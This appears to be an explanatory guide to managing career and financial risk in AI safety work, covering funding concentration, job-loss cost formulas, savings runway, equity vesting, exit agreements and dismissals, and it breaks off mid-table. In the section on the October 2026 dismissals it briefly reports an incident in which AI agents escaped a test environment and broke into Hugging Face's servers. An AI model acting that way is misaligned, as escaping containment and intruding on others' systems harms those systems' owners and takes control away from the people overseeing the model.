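# Managing personal career risk in AI safety work

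## How AI safety jobs end and what a person can lose

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People do this work at the companies that build the systems, at nonprofits, government bodies and universities, and sometimes alone on a grant. The money comes from a fairly small number of companies and donors, plus some governments, so one executive or donor can end a whole group's jobs.

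People who work in AI safety can hedge by setting aside money or time now to reduce the harm if a job ends. For example, they can build up savings or maintain skills that other employers pay for. How much hedging is worth doing depends on how a job is likely to end, which differs a good deal between employers.

### Five arrangements and their usual endings

At an AI company, the usual danger is reorganisation. Management can merge a safety team, split it or put it under someone new without closing it. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI did this once or twice in July 2026. Early in the month, it put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems announced his departure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second such merger in under two years. The Financial Times then reported that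 at the end of the month OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks.

OpenAI denies that it disbanded its Preparedness team. Judging by Constantin's (2026) account in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now own the biological and cyber work, and they disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but the role people signed up for may have ended. A person in that position can end up on full pay doing different work for a manager they did not choose. Companies also dismiss people outright, as OpenAI did in October 2026, but a count of dismissals would miss cases like Preparedness.

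A nonprofit's jobs last only as long as its grants, so they end when a funder declines to renew. AI safety is unusually vulnerable to this because one funder is far larger than the rest. According to estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. The next largest for 2026 are the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million and Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, at $200 million. Adding up the bulletin's rows gives Coefficient about 72% of the listed total in 2025 and 54% in 2026. These shares are rough because some money appears in two rows and the $1 billion is a budget for catastrophic risks generally.

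The number of funders also overstates how many independent sources of money exist, because some funders share the same donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion across all causes, of which only a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he backs Lightcone Commons, a new pooled grant programme. A nonprofit funded by all three therefore depends to a fair extent on one donor.

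FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is more hopeful about its own position. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters and argues that having several will help the organisation cope with changes in funding. That is reasonable but so far untested. Manifund notes that one of the five, a fund belonging to the industry's Frontier Model Forum, already appears to be winding down. Another, Schmidt Sciences, had not announced winners from any of its three 2026 AI safety calls by 1 November.

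Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, so money does not appear short at the moment. The worry is that many nonprofit jobs depend on the same few funding decisions, so if those jobs are lost, they will be lost at the same time.

In government the employer rarely disappears, but the politics around it shift. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by November 2026 had a third name that included "Super Intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It also has no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after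 three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of the parent institute would fill in. Other staff have left, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Someone who went there to publish test results may still have the salary, but for now can't do that part of the job.

Tenured professors have the safest jobs in AI safety, but doctoral students with a few years of funding and postdocs whose contracts end with a grant do much of the university research. Grants can be short. Schmidt Sciences and its partners offered one- to two-year awards for multi-agent safety, and AI Forge, a US government programme for university research, offers about $1.5 million over one year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme.

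A university job also does not guarantee a separate source of funding. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which has data up to 2024, judged that philanthropic funders such as Open Philanthropy were paying for most of the academic safety groups it listed. A postdoc in one of these groups may therefore depend on the same donor as a researcher at a nonprofit.

A fellowship or personal grant ends on a date the holder knows from the start. OpenAI scheduled its safety fellowship to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. That is under five months, so a fellow has to start looking for the next job or grant almost on arrival.

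People who live on grants may have to get their next one from a different funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was for years a main source of small personal grants, with a median of about $25,000. In August 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and shutting it. Manifund reports that institutional friction around grants to individuals was part of the reason. The fund had made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is taking applications, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, took over Coefficient's career-transition grants in September. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, nearly all in 2026, so individuals can still get funding, but they have to keep track of which organisations offer it.

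A person can also lose a grant after it is announced, or even after it is paid. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation from one researcher over public statements it objected to. The worst case came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its Future Fund closed less than a year after opening, and many recipients had to return money they had received since August.

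### The market a person falls back into

How long someone stays out of work depends partly on how many others are looking, and a great many people are looking for junior roles. Technical research fellowships, the usual way into the field, should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*, a notice from one programme, puts acceptance rates at 1–5% for fellowships of its kind and about 3% for its own. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, accepts 4–7%.

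Completing a fellowship does not guarantee a job. Of roughly 650 participants and alumni of nine fellowship programmes, 72 did another fellowship afterwards. Some presumably wanted to, while others may have taken what was available.

The field is short of senior researchers and research managers who could supervise the many juniors. Employers without enough supervisors pick juniors who need little supervision and pass over others they might have trained. Experienced heads of operations are also scarce, and thinner evidence suggests that people who combine technical knowledge with policy experience are too. A research manager who loses a post will therefore probably find another fairly soon, while a fellow with six months in the field has to compete with many other juniors. When a grant that funds them both is cancelled, the manager can be out of work for a few weeks and the fellow for most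 of a year.

There is no published rate of job loss for AI safety, either overall or by type of employer, and no published figure for how long people spend between jobs. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, but that is a snapshot of one selective programme, and it includes anyone who lost two jobs along the way but has one now. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which draws on more than 600 alumni profiles, lists retention after one, two or three years among the questions still to be answered. Any figure for the rate of job loss or the time between jobs is therefore a guess, including those in the worked example below.

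### The person's loss and the world's

When a safety job ends, both the person and the world can lose something. The person can lose income, shares they were promised but haven't yet received, and, if their visa is tied to the job, the right to stay in the country. They can also lose confidence, which is hard to measure but affects how well they search for the next job. The world can lose work that nobody else then does. People who care about the work tend to confuse the personal loss with the loss to the world, so that a threat to the project feels like a threat to their income, or the reverse.

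The loss to the person and the loss to everyone else can easily differ in size. If the Financial Times is right about Preparedness, the staff lost no pay, but the loss to everyone else could be serious because, as Constantin points out, no single team would now hold the whole picture of catastrophic risk. When a junior fellow's grant lapses, the fellow often bears the larger loss, with no income the next month, while somebody equally able may well pick up the project. Senior supervisors are scarce, so one who loses a job may suffer only a small and brief personal loss, but several juniors could lose their guidance at once.

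A researcher's savings hedge only against the personal loss, because they can't restore an evaluation team that has been broken up.

### What the personal loss costs

A job's hazard rate, h, is the rate at which it is liable to end. If the rate stays constant, the chance of losing the job within a year is 1 − e^(−h), and the average tenure is 1/h years. A job with a 25% chance of ending within a year has a hazard rate of about 0.29, and such jobs last about three and a half years on average. The chance of losing the job rises to 44% within two years and 68% within four.

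The rate at which real jobs end changes over time. For a fellowship, it is close to zero until the last day, when the job ends for certain. For nonprofit staff, it jumps whenever a grant comes up for renewal. A constant rate is a tolerable approximation for a company or government job, which could end in any month.

The other quantity is the gap, the time between losing one role and starting the next comparable one. For people who live on grants, the gap is at least as long as the funder takes to decide. BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide on a career-transition grant. The Transformative AI Fund quotes six to eight weeks and warns that it is currently slower, and Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its field-building calls. An applicant whose first proposal fails has to wait for another decision.

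Together these give an expected yearly cost:

**expected yearly cost = p × (G × S + F)**

Here p is the chance of losing the job within the year, G is the gap in months, and S is monthly spending net of other income, such as a partner's pay or unemployment benefit. F is the value of any bonuses or shares a person forfeits by leaving before they are due. The formula has no separate term for lost salary because it already counts the savings spent during the gap, and adding salary would count those months twice.

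Suppose a job has a 25% chance of ending each year, the gap before the next one is six months, net spending is $4,000 a month and no pay is forfeited. The gap would cost 6 × $4,000 = $24,000, so the average loss is a quarter of that, or $6,000 a year. Forfeiting shares worth $20,000 would raise the average to $11,000 a year, but the person would still need $24,000 in cash for the gap.

The $6,000 is useful for comparing offers. A job that carries this risk and pays $10,000 a year more after tax than an otherwise identical safe one still comes out ahead on average. But $6,000 is the wrong figure for deciding how much to save, because any given year costs either nothing or $24,000. An insurer with a thousand such customers could charge each of them $6,000 and roughly break even, provided they did not all lose their jobs at once, but one person has to cover the full $24,000 in a bad year.

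Saving the average annual loss builds a reserve too slowly. Someone who saves $6,000 at the end of each year needs four years to reach $24,000, and has a 68% chance of losing the job before then. If they lose it during the second year, their savings will cover only six weeks of a six-month gap.

The formula also treats the chance of losing a job and the length of the gap as unrelated, but in AI safety they probably aren't. If a large funder withdrew, many people would lose their jobs at about the same time and apply for the same remaining posts, so gaps would be longest when job losses were most common. Someone whose salary ultimately comes from Coefficient could reasonably use nine months instead of the example's six, which raises the cost to $36,000.

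## Savings: how much to hold and what it pays for

The length of time a person can live without pay is their runway. In the example above, $24,000 in savings gives a runway of six months. Benjamin Todd set out how much of it people need in 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months*. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives careers advice, and Todd cofounded it.)

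Todd thought most of the people he advised should have at least 6 to 12 months of savings, and that 12 to 24 could be good for flexibility. Personal finance experts often suggest only three to six months' income, but that is meant for shocks such as illness or redundancy. Todd also wanted people to be able to do useful things that nobody would pay them to do. He knew of a software engineer who moved into AI research by taking a year off to read. This reason for saving more is a little weaker now than in 2015, because BlueDot's career-transition grants pay some people to make that kind of move.

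Runway depends on spending as much as on savings. Todd's example is Stephanie, an imaginary software engineer who spends $2,000 a month and has saved $8,000, enough to last four months. If she lost her job, she could rent out her room, move in with her partner and cut back on restaurants and holidays. Her spending would fall to $1,000 a month, and her savings would last eight months.

Stephanie's friends have found work within three months, so she already has enough saved to get through a job loss. But she would also like to found a startup, and for that she wants another 15 months of savings, which would let her test the idea for a year and then look for a job if it failed. The total is 18 months, or $18,000 at the lower rate of spending. She needs another $10,000 and can save it in 20 months by putting aside a further 10% of her income.

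The plan only works if Stephanie can live on $1,000 a month. At her usual $2,000, the $18,000 would last nine months and run out before she had finished testing the startup. She also needs her partner to keep paying for their home, which is less certain if the same donor funds both of their jobs in AI safety. It is safer to calculate runway at both rates of spending and treat the longer figure as optimistic.

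Some effective altruists think 6 to 12 months of savings is too little. Under one proposal, "earning to save", newcomers would give away about 1% of their disposable income and save at least 10% of their net income until they are financially secure. The target is enough to live comfortably for 12 to 36 months without moving into a parent's basement. The proposal's author once quit a job with about six months' savings, ended up needing 18 months' worth, and was homeless for a while.

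One objection is that many people on professional salaries can save and give at the same time, and that a promise to give later is easy to break. Another is the size of the target. Thirty-six months of spending at $4,000 a month comes to $144,000. An engineer at an AI company might manage that, but someone who saves $1,000 a month would need 12 years. Twelve months seems a reasonable aim for most people in insecure jobs. Saving more, up to 36 months, is for people who can do it quickly or have a specific use for the time.

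### Working out a figure

A person can do better than a general range by using their own numbers:

**reserve = net monthly spending × (months of searching in a bad case + months wanted for changing direction)**

The rule uses a bad case because a reserve that covers only the average search will run out too soon for a large share of people. The length of a bad case is hard to estimate. Todd quoted an average of over seven months for US unemployment in July 2015 and noted that graduates did better, but that figure is too old to plan on and covers every occupation. AI safety has no published figure. A person can get a better estimate by asking a few people who recently lost similar jobs how long they took to find another, and using one of the longer times.

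Here is the rule for two imaginary people. The search times are guesses.

| | Independent researcher on a grant | Salaried engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Net monthly spending | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Search in a bad case | 9 months | 6 months |
| Time to change direction | 3 months | 3 months |
| Reserve needed | $36,000 | $45,000 |
| Amount saved each month | $500 | $3,000 |
| Time to build the reserve from nothing | 6 years | 15 months |

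The researcher's nine months allow two months for one funder to say no, then three for another, then four to find an ordinary job. If the researcher applies to both funders at once, the total falls to seven months. If they also apply three months before the grant ends, both answers arrive by the last day, only the four-month job search is left, and the reserve falls from $36,000 to $21,000. Applying early takes some working time, but it saves a person on a grant more money than any other step in this section.

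The engineer needs more money but can save it within 15 months. If the job has a 25% chance of ending each year, the engineer has about a 30% chance of losing it before the reserve is complete, so it makes sense to save fastest at the start of a new job. The reserve would be $60,000 if it had to cover the nine-month search suggested earlier for people whose pay comes from Coefficient Giving.

A grant will normally end long before the researcher's six years are up. Someone on a five-month fellowship who saves $500 a month leaves with $2,500, which is less than one month's spending. People who want to live on grants therefore need to bring most of their savings from an earlier job, or ask for a grant large enough to save from.

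All of these figures are for savings that a person can access quickly. Shares in their employer are a poor substitute because they may be impossible to sell and can lose value just as the employer starts cutting jobs.

### What a funding gap does to researchers

The best evidence on what happens to researchers when their funding stops for a while comes from medical research in the US. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax records from 2005 to 2018 to follow people who worked in university labs. Each lab had a standard research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. These grants usually last four or five years, and then the head of the lab applies to renew them.

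Tham and colleagues studied only grants that the NIH renewed. They compared labs whose new money arrived on time with labs that waited more than 30 days for it. About a fifth of the labs waited that long, and half of those waits lasted 88 days or less. They tracked how jobs and pay changed in each group around the date the old grant ran out, which accounts for fixed differences between the labs. Before that date, jobs and pay had followed similar trends in both groups.

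About 4,200 of the people studied worked in labs with only one such grant. In those labs, a delay raised the share who were not working in the US by 3 percentage points, and the difference was still there five years later. In labs without a delay, the share rose by about 8 points between the year before the grant ran out and five years after, so a delay made that rise nearly 40% bigger.

Funding delays hurt doctoral students and postdocs most, raising their chance of not working in the US by 6 percentage points. Tham and colleagues found no clear effect on professors, many of whom have permanent contracts. About half of those who dropped out of US work because of a delay appear to have left the country for good, and most published less. People who stayed in work earned about 20% less over the next five years than colleagues whose funding had continued, so the delays did not push them into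 better-paid jobs in industry.

In labs with two or more of these grants, delays had almost no effect on whether people kept their jobs. Heads of labs said in interviews that they could move salaries to another grant while they waited. Some universities offer money to cover a gap, but they said it was usually too little to keep staff. One lab head lost a technician who had already started another job by the time the grant came through.

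Three months' savings would have paid the rent through a typical delay, but they might not have kept most of these people in their careers, because nobody in the lab knew that the money was coming. The NIH approves only about 20% of renewal applications in a given year, so looking for another job was sensible. Waits of more than 90 days also did no more harm than shorter ones, which is odd if people left only because they ran out of money. Tham and colleagues think this is because universities are unable to cover even short gaps. Another possibility is that uncertainty itself drives people out, in which case savings would help them wait but would not help them judge whether waiting was wise.

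The study has no data on personal savings, so it can't settle how much to hold. Its firmest lesson for AI safety is that a postdoc choosing between two labs should ask how many grants pay the salaries, when each one ends and whether the money comes from different donors. Machine learning researchers can probably find well-paid work more easily than most biologists, so their earnings may fall less, but the damage to their research careers could be similar.

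### Two gaps in AI safety

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) is a frank account of running out of money in this field. In it, a programmer in southern Japan describes four years of trying to become a researcher in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, paid for nine months of the programmer's work between January 2019 and January 2020. The rate was $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without income.

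When the money ended, he applied to two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and both turned him down. The AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, had accepted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to live on from March to May. At his old rate, $15,000 in savings would have covered those three months. Instead, he went back to looking for software work.

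Savings would probably not have solved his other problems. rmoehn blamed the rejections on his results, which he thought were not good enough, and on knowing too few people who could vouch for him. He wished he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning before trying to get hired. Three more months might have let him finish a project and meet people at the camp, which could have helped with his next application, but if he had spent them working alone, they might have changed nothing. He seems to have come back to the field in a supporting role. Later in 2020 he began coordinating applications for the same camp, and he has since commented on *I'm leaving AI alignment* on behalf of Ashgro, an organisation that sponsors projects.

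A gap also takes up working time. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, closed its team working on the theory of how intelligent agents reason. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision to close the team, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. For his own sanity he had mostly stopped worrying about money and gone back to research, and had set up a page where readers could pay him directly.

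Demski was well known in the field, and several people signed up to support him, but one reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then offered to make up a salary. Someone less well known would need savings to keep working the same way, and someone who needed next month's rent would have to keep applying.

### Sharing the risk with other people

It is inefficient for everyone to save enough for a bad year when most people won't have one. Todd suggested that a group could share a reserve. Suppose four people each have a 25% chance of losing their job in the next year and would each need $20,000 if they did. If they save separately, they need $80,000 in total. If each puts $5,000 into a shared pot, they have $20,000, enough for the one person who, on average, will lose their job.

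The average hides a problem. If the four risks are independent, the chances for the first year are:

- nobody loses a job: 32%
- one person does, and the pot is just enough: 42%
- two or more do, and the pot falls short: 26%

The odds are worse for a member who has just lost a job. There is a 58% chance that at least one of the other three has lost theirs too, so this member would get the full $20,000 less than half the time, and about $13,700 on average.

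The group can fix much of this by paying in more. If each member puts in $10,000, the pot covers two people and falls short only 5% of the time, and each member still sets aside only half of what they would need alone. If nobody claims in the first year, the money carries over and a later shortfall becomes less likely.

Pooling savings doesn't help if one funder pays all four salaries and withdraws. Everyone then claims at once, and each person gets back only the $5,000 they put in, $15,000 less than they need. Pooling still helps somewhat when the members' funding is only partly linked, which is common in AI safety because several apparently separate funders draw on the same donors.

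A pot therefore works best among people with different kinds of employer, such as a civil servant, an engineer at an AI company, a university lecturer and someone outside AI altogether. But Todd also worried about who would decide whether a member deserved a payout or was freeloading. Friends who work together can judge that more easily than strangers, but they are also the most likely to lose their jobs at the same time. A group would have to agree in advance whether resigning over a safety concern, a real possibility in this field, counts as losing a job. It should also not cover the end of a fixed-term fellowship, since the fellow is certain to need money then.

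Commercial insurance against losing income avoids the arguments that an arrangement between friends could cause, but Todd expected it to cost more because the insurer has to make a profit. Public unemployment benefits also replace some lost income for those who qualify.

### Saving when AI may soon do most work

Many people in AI safety think AI could do most human work within a few years. Some conclude that saving is pointless, others that it is urgent. Often the first group is talking about retirement savings, which have to last for decades, and the second about runway, which only has to last until the next job.

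The case for saving less is that money may be less useful later than it is now. If AI makes people much richer, an extra $1,000 will matter less to them, and if AI kills them, it won't matter at all. Using standard economic theory, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that people who expected either outcome would save less, which would raise interest rates.

A milder version of the idea is to scale retirement savings by the chance that AI does not transform the economy before one retires. Someone who would normally save $500 a month, but sees a 60% chance of such a change, would save $200 and could give the other $300 to causes that need it sooner or add it to their runway.

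The writers best known for expecting a catastrophe offer limited guidance on saving. In *What does it do to your daily life*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that they are not paying into 401(k)s, the US workplace retirement accounts, but that this is not very informative because they could afford to retire tomorrow. They also reject taking out huge loans on the theory that nobody will be around to repay them, because no bank would lend on those terms and they are not willing to lie to one.

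Others accept that the world may survive and still see little point in getting rich first. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* argued in January 2026 that well-off people in Silicon Valley should not spend what may be the most important years in history trying to build a fortune. A follow-up in the blog's *Open Thread 415* said that if the economy and the stock market grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in shares today would become $2.5 million. It also said that savings were worth having because people whose industries AI hits early may have a very bad time before that growth arrives.

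The main argument for saving more is that wages may fall below what people can live on if AI can do their work more cheaply. Barnett (2025) argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might have this effect even though past automation did not. Todd has also moved towards favouring larger savings, and in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) recommended them as protection against a collapse in wages.

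Transformative AI may give people a further reason to save before it arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which households control AI workers in proportion to their wealth when the technology arrives. Households that have saved more than others then get a larger share of the income that used to go to workers, so every household has a reason to build up wealth beforehand.

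Economic models have not settled how people will behave. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) carries the summary of a later paper. Blockworks, a financial news outlet, also credits this paper to Maresca. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the return on safe savings falls almost to zero. People who live on their wages and can't invest in riskier assets save as much as they can, which pushes the return down. The people who most need savings would therefore earn almost nothing on them.

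Much of the disagreement is about who shares in the growth. The argument for saving less because the future will be rich applies only to people who expect to be rich themselves, whether through investments, redistribution or pay. Most AI safety staff live on salaries or grants, and AI may take over research earlier than many other kinds of work. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd cited an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark of a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028.

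Todd also said in that interview that automating part of a job often raises pay for the rest of it. He cited a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold after AGI arrives and only crash years later. Workers would then have some years of very high pay in which to save. It would be rash to count on this, but the possibility makes it less urgent to build a fortune now.

Short AGI timelines change little about how much runway a person needs. Someone whose grant ends next spring has to pay the same rent whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060. A person with short timelines can reasonably cut their pension contributions, after checking whether they would lose employer contributions, but should keep a cash reserve. In the US, savers can withdraw what they paid into a Roth IRA, a personal retirement account, at any time without tax or penalty, so the same money can serve as both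 retirement savings and a reserve.

Investing the reserve in AI companies would be a mistake even for someone who expects them to do very well, because a crash in technology shares could in the same month shrink both the savings and the wealth of the donors who pay for AI safety jobs. Todd suggested that long-term borrowing at a fixed rate might pay off in an AI boom, but for someone with $24,000 saved who spends $4,000 a month, repayments of $1,000 a month would cut the runway from six months to less than five.

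Short timelines matter most in how a person builds the reserve. Todd noted in 2015 that runway is less important for people who think it is especially important to make a difference now. If someone believes their work will matter for only five more years, taking a better-paid job outside the field for one year to save would certainly use up a fifth of that time. Six months without work would use up a tenth, and might never happen. People who already have a safety job and can save a little each month are usually better off staying and saving slowly. Someone with no savings and a grant that ends in March may still need the year outside.

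## Equity, contracts and visas: what leaving costs

A cash reserve can cover rent after a job ends, but several other losses depend on documents a person signed before starting. The share agreement determines how much equity they forfeit, and the employment contract determines how much notice and severance they get. A work visa may give them only weeks to find another employer.

### Leaving before the shares arrive

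AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages on a schedule. Vesting often starts with a cliff, a date before which the employee owns none.

Suppose an engineer receives a $400,000 equity grant that vests over four years with a one-year cliff. On the first anniversary $100,000 vests, and after that about $8,300 vests each month. An engineer who leaves after ten months forfeits the $100,000 due two months later, despite having done most of the work for it. The engineer also loses the other $300,000, but that was pay for work not yet done, and a new employer may offer something similar.

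A company that dismisses someone in month ten normally keeps the shares, so a cliff makes an insecure job worse. Assuming, as before, a 25% chance each year that the job ends, a one-year cliff costs the engineer about $12,000 on average compared with shares that vest daily from the start, and a six-month cliff costs about $3,300.

People who resign can at least choose the date. This engineer would earn $50,000 a month on top of salary by staying for the last two months, so most people would probably wait. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned without waiting in September 2026 because of his concerns about AI safety, and his post announcing it drew over 115 million views. Axios reported that he had been there for four months and that staff have to stay for six before any shares vest. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher company valuation.

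Axios gives no figure for what he gave up. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gives him a stake in a rival of the company he criticised. Most other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and Axios presumes that their shares had vested.

Some companies grant options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. People who leave often have only 90 days to use their vested options before they lapse. Someone with 10,000 options to buy shares at $5 each would need $50,000, and perhaps more for tax, just after their salary stopped, and they might not be able to sell the shares for years. Some employers allow much more time, which can be worth more to a person without savings than a slightly bigger grant.

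### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave a company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff could lose theirs if they refused to sign an exit agreement. The agreement barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had left that April and refused to sign. He said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

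Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the provision, that it embarrassed him, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from the ban on criticising the company, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

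In June 2024 OpenAI said that former staff could take part in its share sales on the same terms as current staff. OpenAI is a private company, so its shares are of little use in an emergency to someone who can't join those sales. In July Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

Kokotajlo therefore no longer faced losing his equity, but he could not have known that when he refused. He had also learned of the terms only after deciding to leave. The power to cancel vested equity was in documents that had governed the shares all along, so a new employee should ask for those documents along with the offer letter.

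### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff at the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI had revealed the incident in July. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

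OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not give specific reasons. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

The three published a joint letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts of what had happened, which Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently, and he saw talking to METR as his job. He said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge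 and walked him out.

Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

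Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three can only describe what it told them. The accounts still show how vulnerable people are to dismissal when their job includes sharing information with outsiders. Written permission stating what they may share, and with whom, would make a misunderstanding less likely and help them explain a dismissal to their next employer, though it would not stop a company that wanted to fire them.

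Neither side appears to have said what happened to the three researchers' pay, severance or shares. A dismissed employee usually loses unvested shares at once and keeps vested ones, unless the contract makes an exception for misconduct. In most of the US, an employer can dismiss someone without notice or a stated reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. An employee in Great Britain can generally claim unfair dismissal after two years' service, and the government plans to reduce that to six months in January 2027.

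### Why employer shares make a poor reserve

Anthropic's flotation shows how quickly the value of shares can change. In November, the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The first trades on 19 November were at $111.50, but the price had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). On 24 November it fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). By 4 December the shares were trading at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

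Imagine someone who spends $4,000 a month and keeps their whole reserve in 215 of these shares, worth about $24,000 at the first trade:

| | Share price | Value of 215 shares | Months of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $24,000 | 6.0 |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $19,000 | 4.7 |
| Low, 24 November | $75.61 | $16,300 | 4.1 |
| 4 December | about $120 | $25,900 | 6.5 |

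The shares recovered within two weeks, so anyone who could wait lost nothing. But people sell shares held as an emergency fund when they can't wait, and nobody knew on 24 November that the price would recover. Employees of Cerebras, an AI chip company, who held on to their shares fared worse, because the price fell sharply in the six months after the company's own flotation, according to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

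Most of Anthropic's staff could not have sold all their shares anyway, because a lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling for a time after a company goes public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) described the rules in the company's filing of 10 November. From the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 10% of the locked-up shares they held as a group, subject to other conditions.

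If that limit applied equally to everyone, an employee with 1,000 shares could have sold 100 on the first day, for about $11,000 at the opening price. That would cover less than three months' spending at $4,000 a month. The other 900 shares would have stayed locked up while the price fell and then recovered.

MarketWatch lists the next release dates as 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with 303 million to 353 million shares released on each date. Another 1.7 billion will be released after the company reports its results for 2026, and more will follow later results until holders can sell all their shares. These totals combine shares held by staff and other shareholders, so an employee needs to check their own agreement to see how many they can sell and when.

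Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch piece, expects the extra supply to push the price down. He may be right, though buyers can read the same dates in the prospectus, so the price may already reflect them. Either way, an employee can't count on selling at today's price next spring.

Long-serving Anthropic employees can have a lot of money at stake. The company's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity at its stock market debut (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, although early staff presumably hold far more than recent ones. Even someone with $2 million in shares could comfortably withstand a 50% fall once they were free to sell. Someone who joined in September may own nothing yet and needs savings as much as anyone at a nonprofit.

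Shares can lose value just when jobs are at risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reported that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below its internal expectations. The company was also struggling to complete a funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. OpenAI has not announced job cuts as a result.

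A sensible approach is to value employer shares at zero when working out runway, and to sell enough at the first opportunity to fill the cash reserve. Anyone who believes in the company can keep the rest. Listed companies often let staff sell only in certain weeks around their results, even after a lock-up ends, so the first opportunity may come a while after the shares vest.

### Notice, severance, benefits and health cover

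The support someone gets after losing a role depends heavily on whether they were an employee. In the comparison below, a grantee is someone who receives a grant directly, and anyone on the payroll of a grant-funded nonprofit counts as an employee.

| | Employee | Contractor | Grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, US | Usually none by law | Depends on the contract | Usually just the end date |
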